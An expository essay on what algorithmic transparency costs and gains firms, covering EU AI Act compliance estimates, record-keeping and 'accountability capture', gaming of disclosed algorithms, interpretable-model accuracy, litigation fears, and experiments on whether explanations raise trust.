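In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission how many hours it would take to meet the requirements being considered for the AI Act. They split each requirement into small activities and gave each activity a standard time, a method the German government uses for its own regulations. They estimated about 37 hours for keeping records on one system and 113 hours for providing information about it.

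Answering queries takes 30 of those 150 hours, more than any other task. Writing instructions for use and describing the system's possible effects on safety and fundamental rights each take 25 hours. Stating who made the system takes seven minutes. Protecting confidential information takes 13 of the 37 hours for records, so part of the extra work exists only because firms also want to keep some information secret.

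Nobody timed real employees doing these tasks. Renda and colleagues checked their figures with companies through a workshop and a questionnaire, which would expose large errors but not moderate ones.

### Records that firms already keep

Firms keep many records whether or not an outsider asks for them. The Cambridge-led study *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, such as usage logs and performance measures. In 47% of the organisations, people kept some records by hand, most often about the system's design and updates.

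Respondents could give several reasons for keeping records. The most common, given by 74%, was monitoring or improving the system's performance. While 65% mentioned checking that the system worked or finding faults, only 31% mentioned legal and regulatory compliance. For many firms, then, the extra work of disclosure would mostly be selecting and explaining records they already keep.

That still leaves a lot of work, because a log of every comment the filter blocked doesn't show why it blocked them. The sample is also limited, because the researchers recruited people through an online platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so some may not have known what records their legal department kept.

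When developers publish documentation voluntarily, they also seem to start with the information they already have. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability, a term close in meaning to explainability. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) similarly found that developers stressed their models' abilities and reliability, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

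An engineer can copy the description of the architecture and the test results from existing files, but a section on fairness may require new tests and someone who knows how to interpret them. That section may also reveal something embarrassing, so gaps in the documentation aren't all due to lack of time.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that development teams often sacrificed good documentation to aims that seemed more pressing, such as getting to market quickly. Hugging Face had tried to help by labelling each model's description a "model card", but those descriptions contained about as much information as ones on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. The study recommends encouraging teams to document a model as they develop it, while they still remember what they did.

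### Accountability capture

Keeping records can also change the work being recorded, an effect Chappidi and colleagues call "accountability capture". They adapt Philip Agre's 1993 argument that before a computer can track an activity, someone has to divide it into steps the computer can register, and people then have to work in those steps. Accountability capture happens when an organisation rearranges its work in this way so that it can later explain itself to a regulator, a customer or its own managers.

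Suppose the news site requires moderators to choose one of eight reasons whenever they overrule the comment filter. An auditor can then count the reasons, but the record can look complete and still be partly wrong. A moderator who restores a comment for two reasons has to pick one, and a moderator in a hurry may always pick the first on the list.

In the survey, 58 of the 100 respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, in many cases for the better, such as by recording customers' details more carefully. However, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

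A respondent could have had one colleague or a whole department in mind, so these figures don't measure how much time or accuracy firms lose. But they do show a problem that counting hours misses. A firm that spends 37 hours on records that staff have falsified has wasted that time, and may also mislead anyone who relies on them.

Staff sometimes have good reason to resist. In 47% of cases, the organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance. If a comment filter's log also shows how fast each moderator works, the moderators will want it to contain as little as possible. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that firms could restrict the use of such records for monitoring employees. Firms would lose little by doing this, and the records would probably become more accurate.

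### Why the official estimates differ so much

The AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements from the Commission's early plans, covering training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Their figures assume an average system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| What the estimate covers | Cost for one system |
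|---|---|
| Keeping records | €4,390 a year |
| All five requirements, if the firm did none of the work before | €29,277 a year |
| All five requirements, minus what firms do anyway | €18,629 a year |
| Certification by an outside body | €23,000 |
| A new quality management system and approval of the first product | €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year |

Records and information together account for about €8,000 of the €29,277, or 27%. Most of the rest pays for oversight staff and security testing. A firm that gives the full figure as the cost of transparency is therefore counting a lot of work that makes the system safer and would be worth doing even if the firm disclosed nothing.

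The last row is much higher because it covers a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects all its products. A company sets one up once, and later products cost much less. The figures come mainly from one expert at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. At the study's workshop, six of the 11 people who responded thought these estimates were the most realistic.

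The estimate also depends on the wage. Renda and colleagues valued an hour of work at €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, but most experts at the workshop thought this too low for people who build AI. Doubling the wage would raise the €29,277 to about €53,000. The study also leaves out the cost of lawyers, although companies expected to need them and it quotes legal fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. Five hours of legal work at the lowest rate would cost more than all 37 hours of staff time for keeping records.

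The third row depends on how much of the work firms already do, which the study assumed rather than measured. It assumed that information technology, the best-prepared sector, could avoid half the cost, and it ranked the other sectors by how heavily they use data. It assumed that transport companies could at first avoid less than 6%.

Estimates for the whole economy differ even more. In 2021 Mueller, an analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the draft law would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a smaller firm with one high-risk system. CEPS, the research institute that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its figures.

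CEPS was defending its own work, but the arithmetic supports its defence. Under the study's higher forecast, AI investment in the EU totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025. Compliance adds 17% to the cost of one system, and 17% of €182 billion is about €31 billion. This calculation assumes that every AI system is high-risk and that firms had done none of the work before. If 10% of systems are high-risk and firms' existing work is subtracted, the same study gives about €2.4 billion. CEPS acknowledges that the 10% was an assumption.

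The €400,000 figure is easier to defend, at least for some firms, because it matches the top of the range for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would be "misleading". *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) also points out that the Commission excluded some costs that its supporting study had counted.

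Leaving out the quality system makes sense for an established medical device maker, but much less for a start-up, which is less likely to have one. The study estimates that a firm with 50 employees would pay about four-fifths as much in the first year as one with 100, because many of the costs do not depend on the firm's size.

None of these figures includes the cost of launching a product late, which Renda and colleagues acknowledge but do not estimate. This omission matters because those who object to the extra work predict that it will delay products.

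### The EU's attempt to reduce the paperwork

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projected savings of about €297 million to €433 million. One measure would let "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, use the simpler technical documentation that the Act already allowed smaller firms. Eunews (2025) reported that simplifications of this kind were expected to save at least €225 million a year.

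Both these savings and the costs they would reduce are forecasts, since the rules for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare.

The proposal is now law. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text keeps the simpler documentation, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

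The new law also postpones the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Employers' duty to tell workers about high-risk systems is delayed along with these rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published by then.

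In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. That time may still help a small firm. Without the standards, the firm has to pay a lawyer to guess how much documentation is enough, and may write far more than it needs to. Finished standards might solve that problem, but a shorter form doesn't.

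### When documentation pays for itself

Documentation can save money by exposing mistakes. An engineer who has to write down where a comment filter's training data came from may notice that the data contains almost no comments in Spanish, and fix this before the filter starts blocking Spanish-speaking readers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that documenting an algorithm takes 60 hours at $100 an hour, or $6,000, and that a serious failure would cost the firm $500,000. The work breaks even if it lowers the probability of that failure by 1.2 percentage points (6,000 ÷ 500,000), for example from 5% to 3.8%. The break-even point varies greatly with the firm's circumstances.

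| Situation | Cost of documentation | Firm's loss if the algorithm fails | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One important algorithm | $6,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 points |
| The same, with 20 hours of updates in each of the next two years | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2 points |
| The same as the first, but an hour spent on the product would earn $300 | $18,000 | $500,000 | 3.6 points |
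| One of a start-up's 20 small models | $6,000 | $20,000 | 30 points |
| One of those 20 models, using a shared template that cuts the work to 10 hours | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5 points |
| One important algorithm, with outsiders bearing 90% of the loss | $6,000 | $50,000 | 12 points |

The third row comes closest to the objection that people's time is better spent on the product. Tripling the value of an hour triples the threshold, but the threshold is still low for an algorithm whose failure would be expensive.

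The start-up has a much better case. Documenting all 20 models from scratch would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's time, and is unlikely to cut the risk of failure by 30 points. A template might make the work worthwhile, and the start-up could document only the models that affect people most. Estimates that express compliance costs as a percentage of a system's price hide this problem. At 17%, compliance for a €20,000 model would cost €3,400 a year, but describing the model's effects on people's rights may take as long as for one that costs ten times as much.

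In the last row, documentation is worthwhile for society but not for the firm. If it lowered the probability of failure by five percentage points, the firm would spend $6,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,500, so it would sensibly refuse. But the same $6,000 would avoid $25,000 in expected losses when everyone's losses are counted. A lender whose algorithm wrongly refuses people may be in this position, because the refused applicants bear most of the harm. Its complaint about the extra work can be sincere and still be a poor reason to exempt it from a disclosure law.

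If the firm would have tested the algorithm anyway, the calculation has to leave out both the hours spent on testing and the failures that testing prevents, because neither results from documentation.

The fall in probability is the hardest number to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 3.8% at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need to follow about 4,600 documented projects and as many undocumented ones. No ordinary firm has that many, so a manager who claims that documentation does or doesn't pay for itself is making a judgement.

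### Do users reward documentation?

Documentation may also attract users, a benefit that is easier to measure. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed the documentation of 32,111 models on Hugging Face and found that most models with many downloads had a model card. This is weak evidence that model cards attract users, because the developers of a popular model have more reason to write one.

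The researchers therefore also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. They found that this was "moderately correlated" with an increase in weekly downloads.

This is better evidence than a comparison of popular and unpopular models, because the researchers changed the documentation themselves, but it only modestly supports the claim that documentation is worth the effort. The experiment covered only 42 models, all already popular, and a new card might do more or less for a little-known model. Downloads from Hugging Face also usually earn the developer no money. And because the researchers wrote the cards, the experiment can't show whether the gain in users would have been worth the developers' time.

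The result also applies mainly to people who choose a model themselves and need to know how to use it. It gives a vendor no reason to expect extra sales from informing people who had no say in the choice, such as refused borrowers.

### Drafting with language models

Firms could reduce the work by having a language model write the first draft. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of documentation formats published between 2018 and 2023, found that people filled in 78% of them by hand.

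The hours in the Commission's study give a rough idea of the possible saving. If a language model halved the roughly 70 hours needed to describe how the system works, write the instructions and answer queries, the firm would save 35 hours, about a tenth of the 343 that the study allows for all five requirements. At €32 an hour, that is about €1,100 out of €29,277. An AI agent that also ran the tests would save more.

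Drafting is easiest to automate where the facts already exist in code, logs or test results. A language model can turn a table of error rates into a readable paragraph, but it can't report error rates that nobody has measured. If nobody recorded where the training comments came from, the model may give a plausible but wrong source, and readers can't tell that sentence from the accurate ones around it. Someone who knows the system has to check the draft, and that is often the engineer whose time the firm wanted to save.

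## Gaming, accuracy and legal exposure

Firms also keep algorithms secret for reasons that nobody wrote on the workshop cards. They often argue that people would game a transparent algorithm, or that transparent algorithms are less accurate. Another reason, which they seldom admit, is fear of lawsuits.

### When disclosure leads to gaming

Gaming means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm without deserving it. Credit bureaus, insurers and tax authorities give it as a reason for secrecy. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes how the Consumers Union, an American consumer group, tried to obtain the scoring models of several insurers, including AIG and State Farm. The insurers won by claiming trade secrecy and arguing that the public was better off if the models stayed hidden. The US tax authority hides the formula that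 helps it choose which returns to audit, and does not tell taxpayers their own scores.

The worry about gaming is reasonable, because a trick that works on an algorithm works wherever that algorithm is used, while an applicant who fools one interviewer gets only one undeserved job offer. An interviewer may also notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it, but an algorithm's scoring stays the same until somebody changes it.

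But most disclosures don't make gaming much easier. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure can cause serious harm in this way only if four conditions hold at once:

- The algorithm measures a loose stand-in for what really matters.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change does not make them more deserving.

The table applies these conditions to two ways of screening applicants for a job that involves spreadsheets.

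| Condition | Counting keywords in résumés | Setting a spreadsheet test |
|---|---|---|
| Loose stand-in | Yes, because anyone can write "spreadsheets" | No, if the test resembles the job |
| Changeable | Yes | Yes, with practice |
| Worth the cost | Yes, it takes a minute | For some applicants, but learning takes time |
| No real improvement | Yes, for applicants who lack the skill | No, because practice improves the skill |

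The employer has a good reason to keep its keywords secret but little reason to hide that it tests spreadsheet skills. It does have a reason to withhold the exact questions, because applicants could memorise the answers without learning anything else.

Even with keywords, gaming is only part of what would happen. Suppose 250 résumés contain the right word, and 150 of them come from people who can do the job. After the employer publishes the word, 100 more applicants add it, half of whom have the skill but had described it differently. The employer has to interview 100 more people but finds 50 good candidates whom the algorithm would have wrongly rejected. But if every unqualified applicant added the word too, the screen would become useless.

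A measure that people can game easily is usually a poor one to begin with. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants staff who are devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who once volunteered for ten hours, it will attract people who wanted to improve their college applications. Few people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, about 2,600 hours, just to meet a stricter test and get the job. But some accurate measures are also easy to game. Visits to a gang's secret hideout may identify its members very accurately, but only until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

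Much of what outsiders want to know about an algorithm, such as its goal and training data, would not help them game it, because they cannot change either. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* gives the example of a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime but uses an algorithm that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who learns this cannot exploit it, but can argue that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. Complex algorithms are also harder to game than they look, because someone may have to change many features in a coordinated way to alter the result.

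The objection is much stronger for the comment filter from the New York University workshop. If the site published the words that trigger the filter, spammers could easily misspell them and keep posting spam. The site could then update the filter. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky describe this kind of contest as a dance of moves and countermoves. Uber's drivers, for instance, used online forums to coordinate ways of gaming its software, and Uber kept closing the loopholes. Repeatedly updating the filter takes work, so the site has a sound reason to withhold the trigger words, though not the filter's error rates.

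### How publishing an algorithm can help the firm

A firm may benefit from publishing its algorithm even if everyone then games part of it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring.

In the model, a firm offers a fixed wage and wants to hire strong applicants, but it can't tell directly who is strong, so it relies on two features. One is causal, meaning that it makes people better at the job. The main example is education, which strong applicants can acquire more easily than weak ones. The other is correlational, meaning that it is more common among strong applicants but has no effect on their work. Anyone can acquire it very easily. The paper's example is wearing glasses.

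Suppose a firm's algorithm favours applicants who are educated and wear glasses. Applicants already know that education counts, but they learn about the glasses only if the firm publishes the algorithm. Everyone then puts on glasses, and the firm can no longer use them to tell applicants apart.

Suppose 100 people apply for a short contract that pays $100 (the numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions). Half of them are strong. A strong worker produces $150 of value and a weak one nothing, but a training course adds $40 to either's output. Eighty percent of the strong applicants wear glasses, as do 20% of the weak ones. Counting both money and effort, the course costs a strong applicant $50 and a weak one $120.

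If the firm keeps its algorithm secret, it hires the people with glasses. A strong applicant who skips the course has an 80% chance of the job, worth $80 on average. Taking the course would guarantee the job but leave only $50 after its cost, so strong applicants skip it. Weak applicants skip it too. The firm hires 40 strong workers and 10 weak ones. They produce $6,000 and are paid $5,000, so the firm makes a profit of $1,000.

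Once the firm publishes the algorithm and everyone wears glasses, an untrained applicant is worth only $75 on average, less than the wage. The firm therefore hires only people who have taken the course. Strong applicants now take it because they end up $50 better off than if they weren't hired, while weak applicants don't because it would cost them more than the job pays. The firm hires 50 trained, strong workers, each of whom produces $190, and its profit rises to $4,500. It also makes no hiring mistakes, whereas under secrecy it turned away 10 strong applicants and hired 10 weak ones.

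The result depends heavily on what the course costs each group.

| Cost to strong and weak applicants | Who takes the course under secrecy | Who takes it after publication | Profit under secrecy | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $120 | Nobody | Strong applicants | $1,000 | $4,500 |
| $50 and $90 | Nobody | Everyone | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $110 and $130 | Nobody | Nobody | $1,000 | $0 |
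| $5 and $10 | Everyone | Everyone | $3,000 | $1,500 |

In the second row, the firm can no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones, but it gains because all its workers are trained. Publishing pays only if the course adds more than $35 to a worker's output. If it added $30 instead of $40, the profit after publication would be $500, and the firm would do better to keep the algorithm secret.

In the last two rows, publication doesn't change who takes the course, so the firm loses the information it got from the glasses and gains nothing. The argument for publishing therefore fails if the causal feature is too hard for anyone to acquire, or so easy that everyone acquires it anyway. It also fails where no such feature exists, as with a comment filter, because spammers can't improve their spam in a way that makes readers want it.

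Wang and colleagues find that publishing an algorithm can help a firm when its correlational features predict well, even though that is when firms might expect to lose most from publishing. Under secrecy, a good correlational feature can discourage people from acquiring the skills the firm wants. Suppose the course costs strong applicants only $15 but still costs weak ones $120. If 80% of strong applicants wear glasses, they take the course even under secrecy, because a certain $85 is better than an average of $80. If 90% of them wear glasses (and 10% of weak applicants do), skipping the course is worth an average of $90, so they skip it. Publishing the algorithm then gives them a reason to take it.

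One weakness of the model is that secrecy can lead to more than one stable outcome. In the first row, strong applicants might all take the course even under secrecy, and the firm might hire only people who had taken it. Publishing the algorithm would then change nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the outcome they like best, in this case skipping the course. But thousands of applicants who have never met may not be able to coordinate on that outcome, and many employers already insist on qualifications. The model shows that publishing an algorithm can benefit the firm, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

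Transparency also doesn't necessarily make applicants better off. In the first row, publication leaves each strong applicant with $50 instead of an average of $80, and each weak applicant with nothing instead of $20. Wang and colleagues find that applicants prefer secrecy in most of the cases where the firm prefers transparency. However, the model includes only wages and the cost of training, not the value of understanding a rejection or being able to challenge it.

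### Whether transparent algorithms are less accurate

Explaining a model and replacing it are different requests, and the objection about accuracy applies only to the second. A firm can use a tool such as SHAP to explain its existing model without changing the predictions, so accuracy stays the same. The explanation may be wrong or misleading, but that is a separate problem.

A firm might instead have to replace its model with one that people can follow, such as a short decision tree, which sorts cases using a few yes-or-no questions. This could make the predictions worse.

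*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two simple types of model with two complex ones, testing how accurate they were and how well people understood them. It used two real datasets, one on Portuguese pupils at risk of failing and one on house prices in King County, Washington, where a model could help tax assessors decide which homes to inspect.

The simple and complex models performed similarly on general measures, such as the share of all predictions that were right. The complex models did better only on measures designed for the task, such as how often a model was right about the 25% of cases it ranked highest.

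That exception could matter to a school that can afford tutors for only a quarter of its pupils, because it needs the model to be right about that quarter. Suppose the school has 400 pupils and 100 places, and 70 of the pupils a complex model picks need help, compared with 65 of those a simple model picks. The simple model would give five more places to pupils who don't need them. The school would have to decide whether a model that is easier to follow is worth those five places.

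A simple model might not be easier to follow than a complex one. Bell and colleagues asked people to predict what each model would decide and to identify the feature that mattered most. They found no statistically significant difference in how well people understood the simple and complex models. People who saw a decision tree often chose the question at the top as the most important, even when it wasn't. Checking a model for errors is a different task, and an expert might still find that easier with a simple model.

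More recent work has not settled how much accuracy a simpler model loses. Cofone and Strandburg wrote in 2026 that the loss may often be small, citing this same 2022 study. Agarwal showed, within a formal framework, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The two findings are compatible, because the more complex classifier may be only slightly better, and a developer with limited data may not find it.

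Both datasets in the 2022 study were tables of facts about pupils or houses. The results therefore apply to many loan and hiring algorithms, but not to systems that write text or recognise images, because a short decision tree can't realistically replace those. A developer of a large language model can fairly say that a simple replacement would be much worse, but that doesn't justify withholding the model's error rates or a summary of its training data, since disclosing them requires no change to the model.

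Firms also choose how complex their algorithms are. Cofone and Strandburg warn that a firm may deliberately pick a model nobody can understand when a transparent one could do the job nearly as well. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain should therefore be able to say which simpler models it tried and how they performed.

### How a record of flaws can help the other side

A firm that fears lawsuits has good reason not to say so, because admitting it would suggest that the firm has something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg list liability among a firm's private costs of disclosure, along with damage to its reputation and the loss of its freedom to decide as it likes.

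Suppose an engineer at a bank tests its lending algorithm in March and reports in a memo that it wrongly refuses women twice as often as men. The managers postpone the repair. In November a woman the bank turned down sues, and her lawyers obtain the memo.

The memo gives her evidence of the flaw that she would otherwise have had to pay an expert to find. It also shows that the bank knew about the flaw, which can matter a great deal where the law punishes deliberate or reckless conduct more severely than honest mistakes. And because the memo is dated, every wrongful refusal after March looks like a choice.

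A cautious lawyer might therefore tell engineers to describe problems vaguely or discuss them by phone. The bank might even decide not to run the test. That would be the worst outcome for its customers, because any flaws the test would have revealed would go unfixed.

But ignorance doesn't fully protect a firm. In a negligence case, a court can ask what a careful firm would have discovered. Some discrimination claims depend on a practice's effects, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the firm knew about them. Records can also help a firm defend itself. If the bank had fixed the algorithm in April, the same memo would have been good evidence that it took care.

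Amazon's experience shows why a company's decision after a test matters. The company built an algorithm to screen résumés, found in testing that it was biased against women, and scrapped it. The public learned of this from a 2018 Reuters report. If Amazon had kept using the tool, the test results would have been valuable evidence for any woman it rejected.

This reasoning gives firms a strong incentive to write less, but Cofone and Strandburg infer the motive from firms' interests and do not measure its effect on their documents. Other evidence is ambiguous, because fear of lawsuits might explain why developers neglect fairness in their model cards and why Meta became vaguer about its training data, but so might the extra work and growing competition.

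New York's layoff form is a slightly better comparison. Employers left its automation box empty while companies freely blamed AI for layoffs in public, perhaps because a statement on an official form can have legal consequences. But replacing staff with software is legal, so the form is weak evidence of how firms record flaws that might be illegal.

Researchers could compare what a firm writes about the same flaw in a public document and in one protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. They could also check whether firms' test reports become vaguer after a competitor loses a lawsuit because of its own records.

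### Telling fear of lawsuits from a sincere claim

Outsiders can check whether a firm's stated reason for secrecy fits what it withholds, even though they can't observe its motives. A firm that is worried only about competitors or gaming should be willing to release information that wouldn't help competitors or people trying to game its algorithm.

| Request | A firm worried about competitors | A firm worried about gaming | A firm worried about lawsuits |
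|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates for each group of applicants | Can usually agree | Can agree | Has reason to refuse |
| Exact features and weights | Has reason to refuse | Has reason to refuse if applicants can change the features | Has reason to refuse if they look discriminatory |
| A confidential audit | Can agree | Can agree | Has reason to refuse if a court could obtain the report |
| Details of a version it no longer uses | Can agree once the methods are out of date | Can agree if the new version works differently | Has reason to refuse while people can still sue over it |

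A request for error rates by group reveals the most about why a firm resists disclosure. Competitors could learn almost nothing about the design from these rates, and applicants could not use them to game the system, but they could be the main evidence in a discrimination case. A firm that cites trade secrets when it refuses to release them probably has another reason, though not necessarily a guilty one. It may never have measured them, or it may fear that journalists will misread them.

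An algorithm's mistakes can also cast doubt on the claim that disclosure would let people game it. If a hiring screen already lets through many unqualified applicants, the employer evidently tolerates that kind of error, so insisting on secrecy to prevent a few more is odd. Cofone and Strandburg use such inconsistencies in their test for when the law should require disclosure. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls a feeling that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy and explainability.

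Many firms probably have several motives at once. A lender may sincerely fear that competitors will copy its model and also be relieved that nobody can see how often it wrongly refuses women. A regulator could tell these motives apart by offering a confidential audit whose findings nobody may use in court. If a lender rejected an ordinary confidential audit but accepted this one, fear of lawsuits probably explains the rejection. However, the women it wrongly refused could not use the audit to prove their case.

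## Does disclosure make people trust the algorithm?

Supporters of transparency, including the New York University researchers behind the workshops, often argue that openness builds trust. Whether it does depends on what they mean by trust.

A firm usually wants people to trust its algorithm more, but the public needs trust that matches the algorithm's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. Trusting an algorithm is also different from being willing to use it. A delivery rider may distrust the app that assigns orders but still use it because no other app offers work. An investor may trust an algorithm's advice and ignore it out of caution.

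Suppose a bank's loan officers use two algorithms to predict whether borrowers will repay. They believe each is right 80% of the time, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. If the vendors publish these figures and the officers believe them, trust in the better algorithm rises by ten points and trust in the worse one falls by ten. Average trust stays the same, but the officers now know which algorithm to rely on. A truthful disclosure about a poor algorithm should lower trust, so disclosure may have worked even when an experiment finds no average increase in trust.

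Langer and König point out that people who trust a system too little ignore its recommendations, which makes the system redundant, while people who trust it too much stop supervising it. A vendor has an obvious reason to address undue distrust, but less reason to discourage excessive trust, at least until something goes badly wrong.

### A disappointing grade

The best-known experiment on how much to disclose took place in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, generous or careless graders. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, randomly varied what 103 students were told. One group saw only their final grade. A second also read a short explanation of the adjustment. A third saw all of this plus the individual grades their peers had given them, with the adjustments.

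The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The table separates students whose grade was more than two points below the grade they had given themselves.

| What students saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
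|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, an explanation and the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students who read the explanation trusted the system more than those who saw only the grade. The gain disappeared when students also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail either confused them or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. Across all students, the level of transparency had no significant effect on trust.

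The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students partly because satisfied students who read it reported less trust than those who saw only their grade. Kizilcec treats the differences among satisfied students as chance, which is reasonable because each group was small. But the groups of disappointed students were small too, so the exact size of their gain in trust is uncertain.

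The experiment also didn't test whether the grading deserved the students' trust. The explanation told them that the algorithm corrected for bias, which might have reassured them just as much if the correction had been faulty. A student who wanted to find a mistake would have needed the individual grades, but disclosing those removed the gain in trust. The disclosure that most reassures people about a decision may therefore be of little use for checking it.

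A more recent experiment, with 1,107 workers for a large Chinese food delivery platform, also found that too much explanation can backfire. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that workers accepted an algorithm's decisions more readily if they were told what would have led to a better result. They also responded well to explanations of their own case rather than the system in general. But combining the two reduced acceptance, which the researchers attributed to information overload.

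The finding is encouraging for the EU's Court of Justice, which suggested the first kind of explanation in the Austrian credit case. However, a platform benefits when people accept its decisions, whether or not those decisions are fair. In the researchers' example of a good explanation, the platform advises a rider to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds to improve a rating. This advice doesn't show the rider whether the low rating was justified.

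### Overruling the algorithm at Tapestry

People's ratings of an algorithm may not match what they do with it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines real decisions at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store.

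For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and information such as promotions and holidays. The allocators could follow the simple algorithm's reasoning but not the model's. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they were more likely to accept the model's recommendations, and they performed better with it.

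The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators made up a story about how it had gone wrong and overruled it. They believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that overruling the simple algorithm led to lower revenue and more items selling out in situations where the two algorithms were about equally good. The allocators couldn't dispute the machine-learning model's recommendations in the same way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the model.

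This is good evidence that people who understand an algorithm don't necessarily use it better. It is weaker evidence about disclosure, because the experiment compared two different algorithms instead of explaining the same one to only some staff. The colleagues' involvement also makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from opacity. A firm that wants staff to follow a good algorithm could involve their colleagues in testing it and still explain how it works.

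A French experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) worked with a leading robo-adviser, an online service whose algorithm recommends investments. They showed randomly chosen clients charts explaining their recommended level of risk, while the others saw the usual screen. The charts did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation, and did not increase their engagement with the platform.

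Some desktop users who had already chosen a safer portfolio than the algorithm recommended moved even further from its advice when they saw the charts. But this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for clients' experience with the platform. The explanation brought the firm no extra business, but there was little sign that it did harm either. Rejecting a recommendation is also not always a mistake, because a client who knows they will soon need the money may have good reason to take less risk than the algorithm suggests.

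Surveys tend to give more favourable results. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, asked representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy to judge six systems in areas such as health, finance and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the algorithm decide, though privacy worries persisted. The results may differ from those for the robo-adviser because survey respondents had nothing to lose by agreeing, while the robo-adviser's clients were investing their own savings.

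Explanations also seem to help when a public authority refuses or accuses someone. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two imaginary cases, a rejected visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud, to test separately the effects of access to the algorithm and an explanation of its decision. People trusted the decision more when it was explained. According to the entry of the same name in FORRT's database of replications, a 2025 study confirmed this result. Access also mattered in the replication, unlike in the original, so it is less clear whether knowing that outsiders can inspect an algorithm reassures people.

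### The average effect

The average effect of explanations on trust is positive but small. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate, but it means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed greatly between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular disclosure will affect trust.

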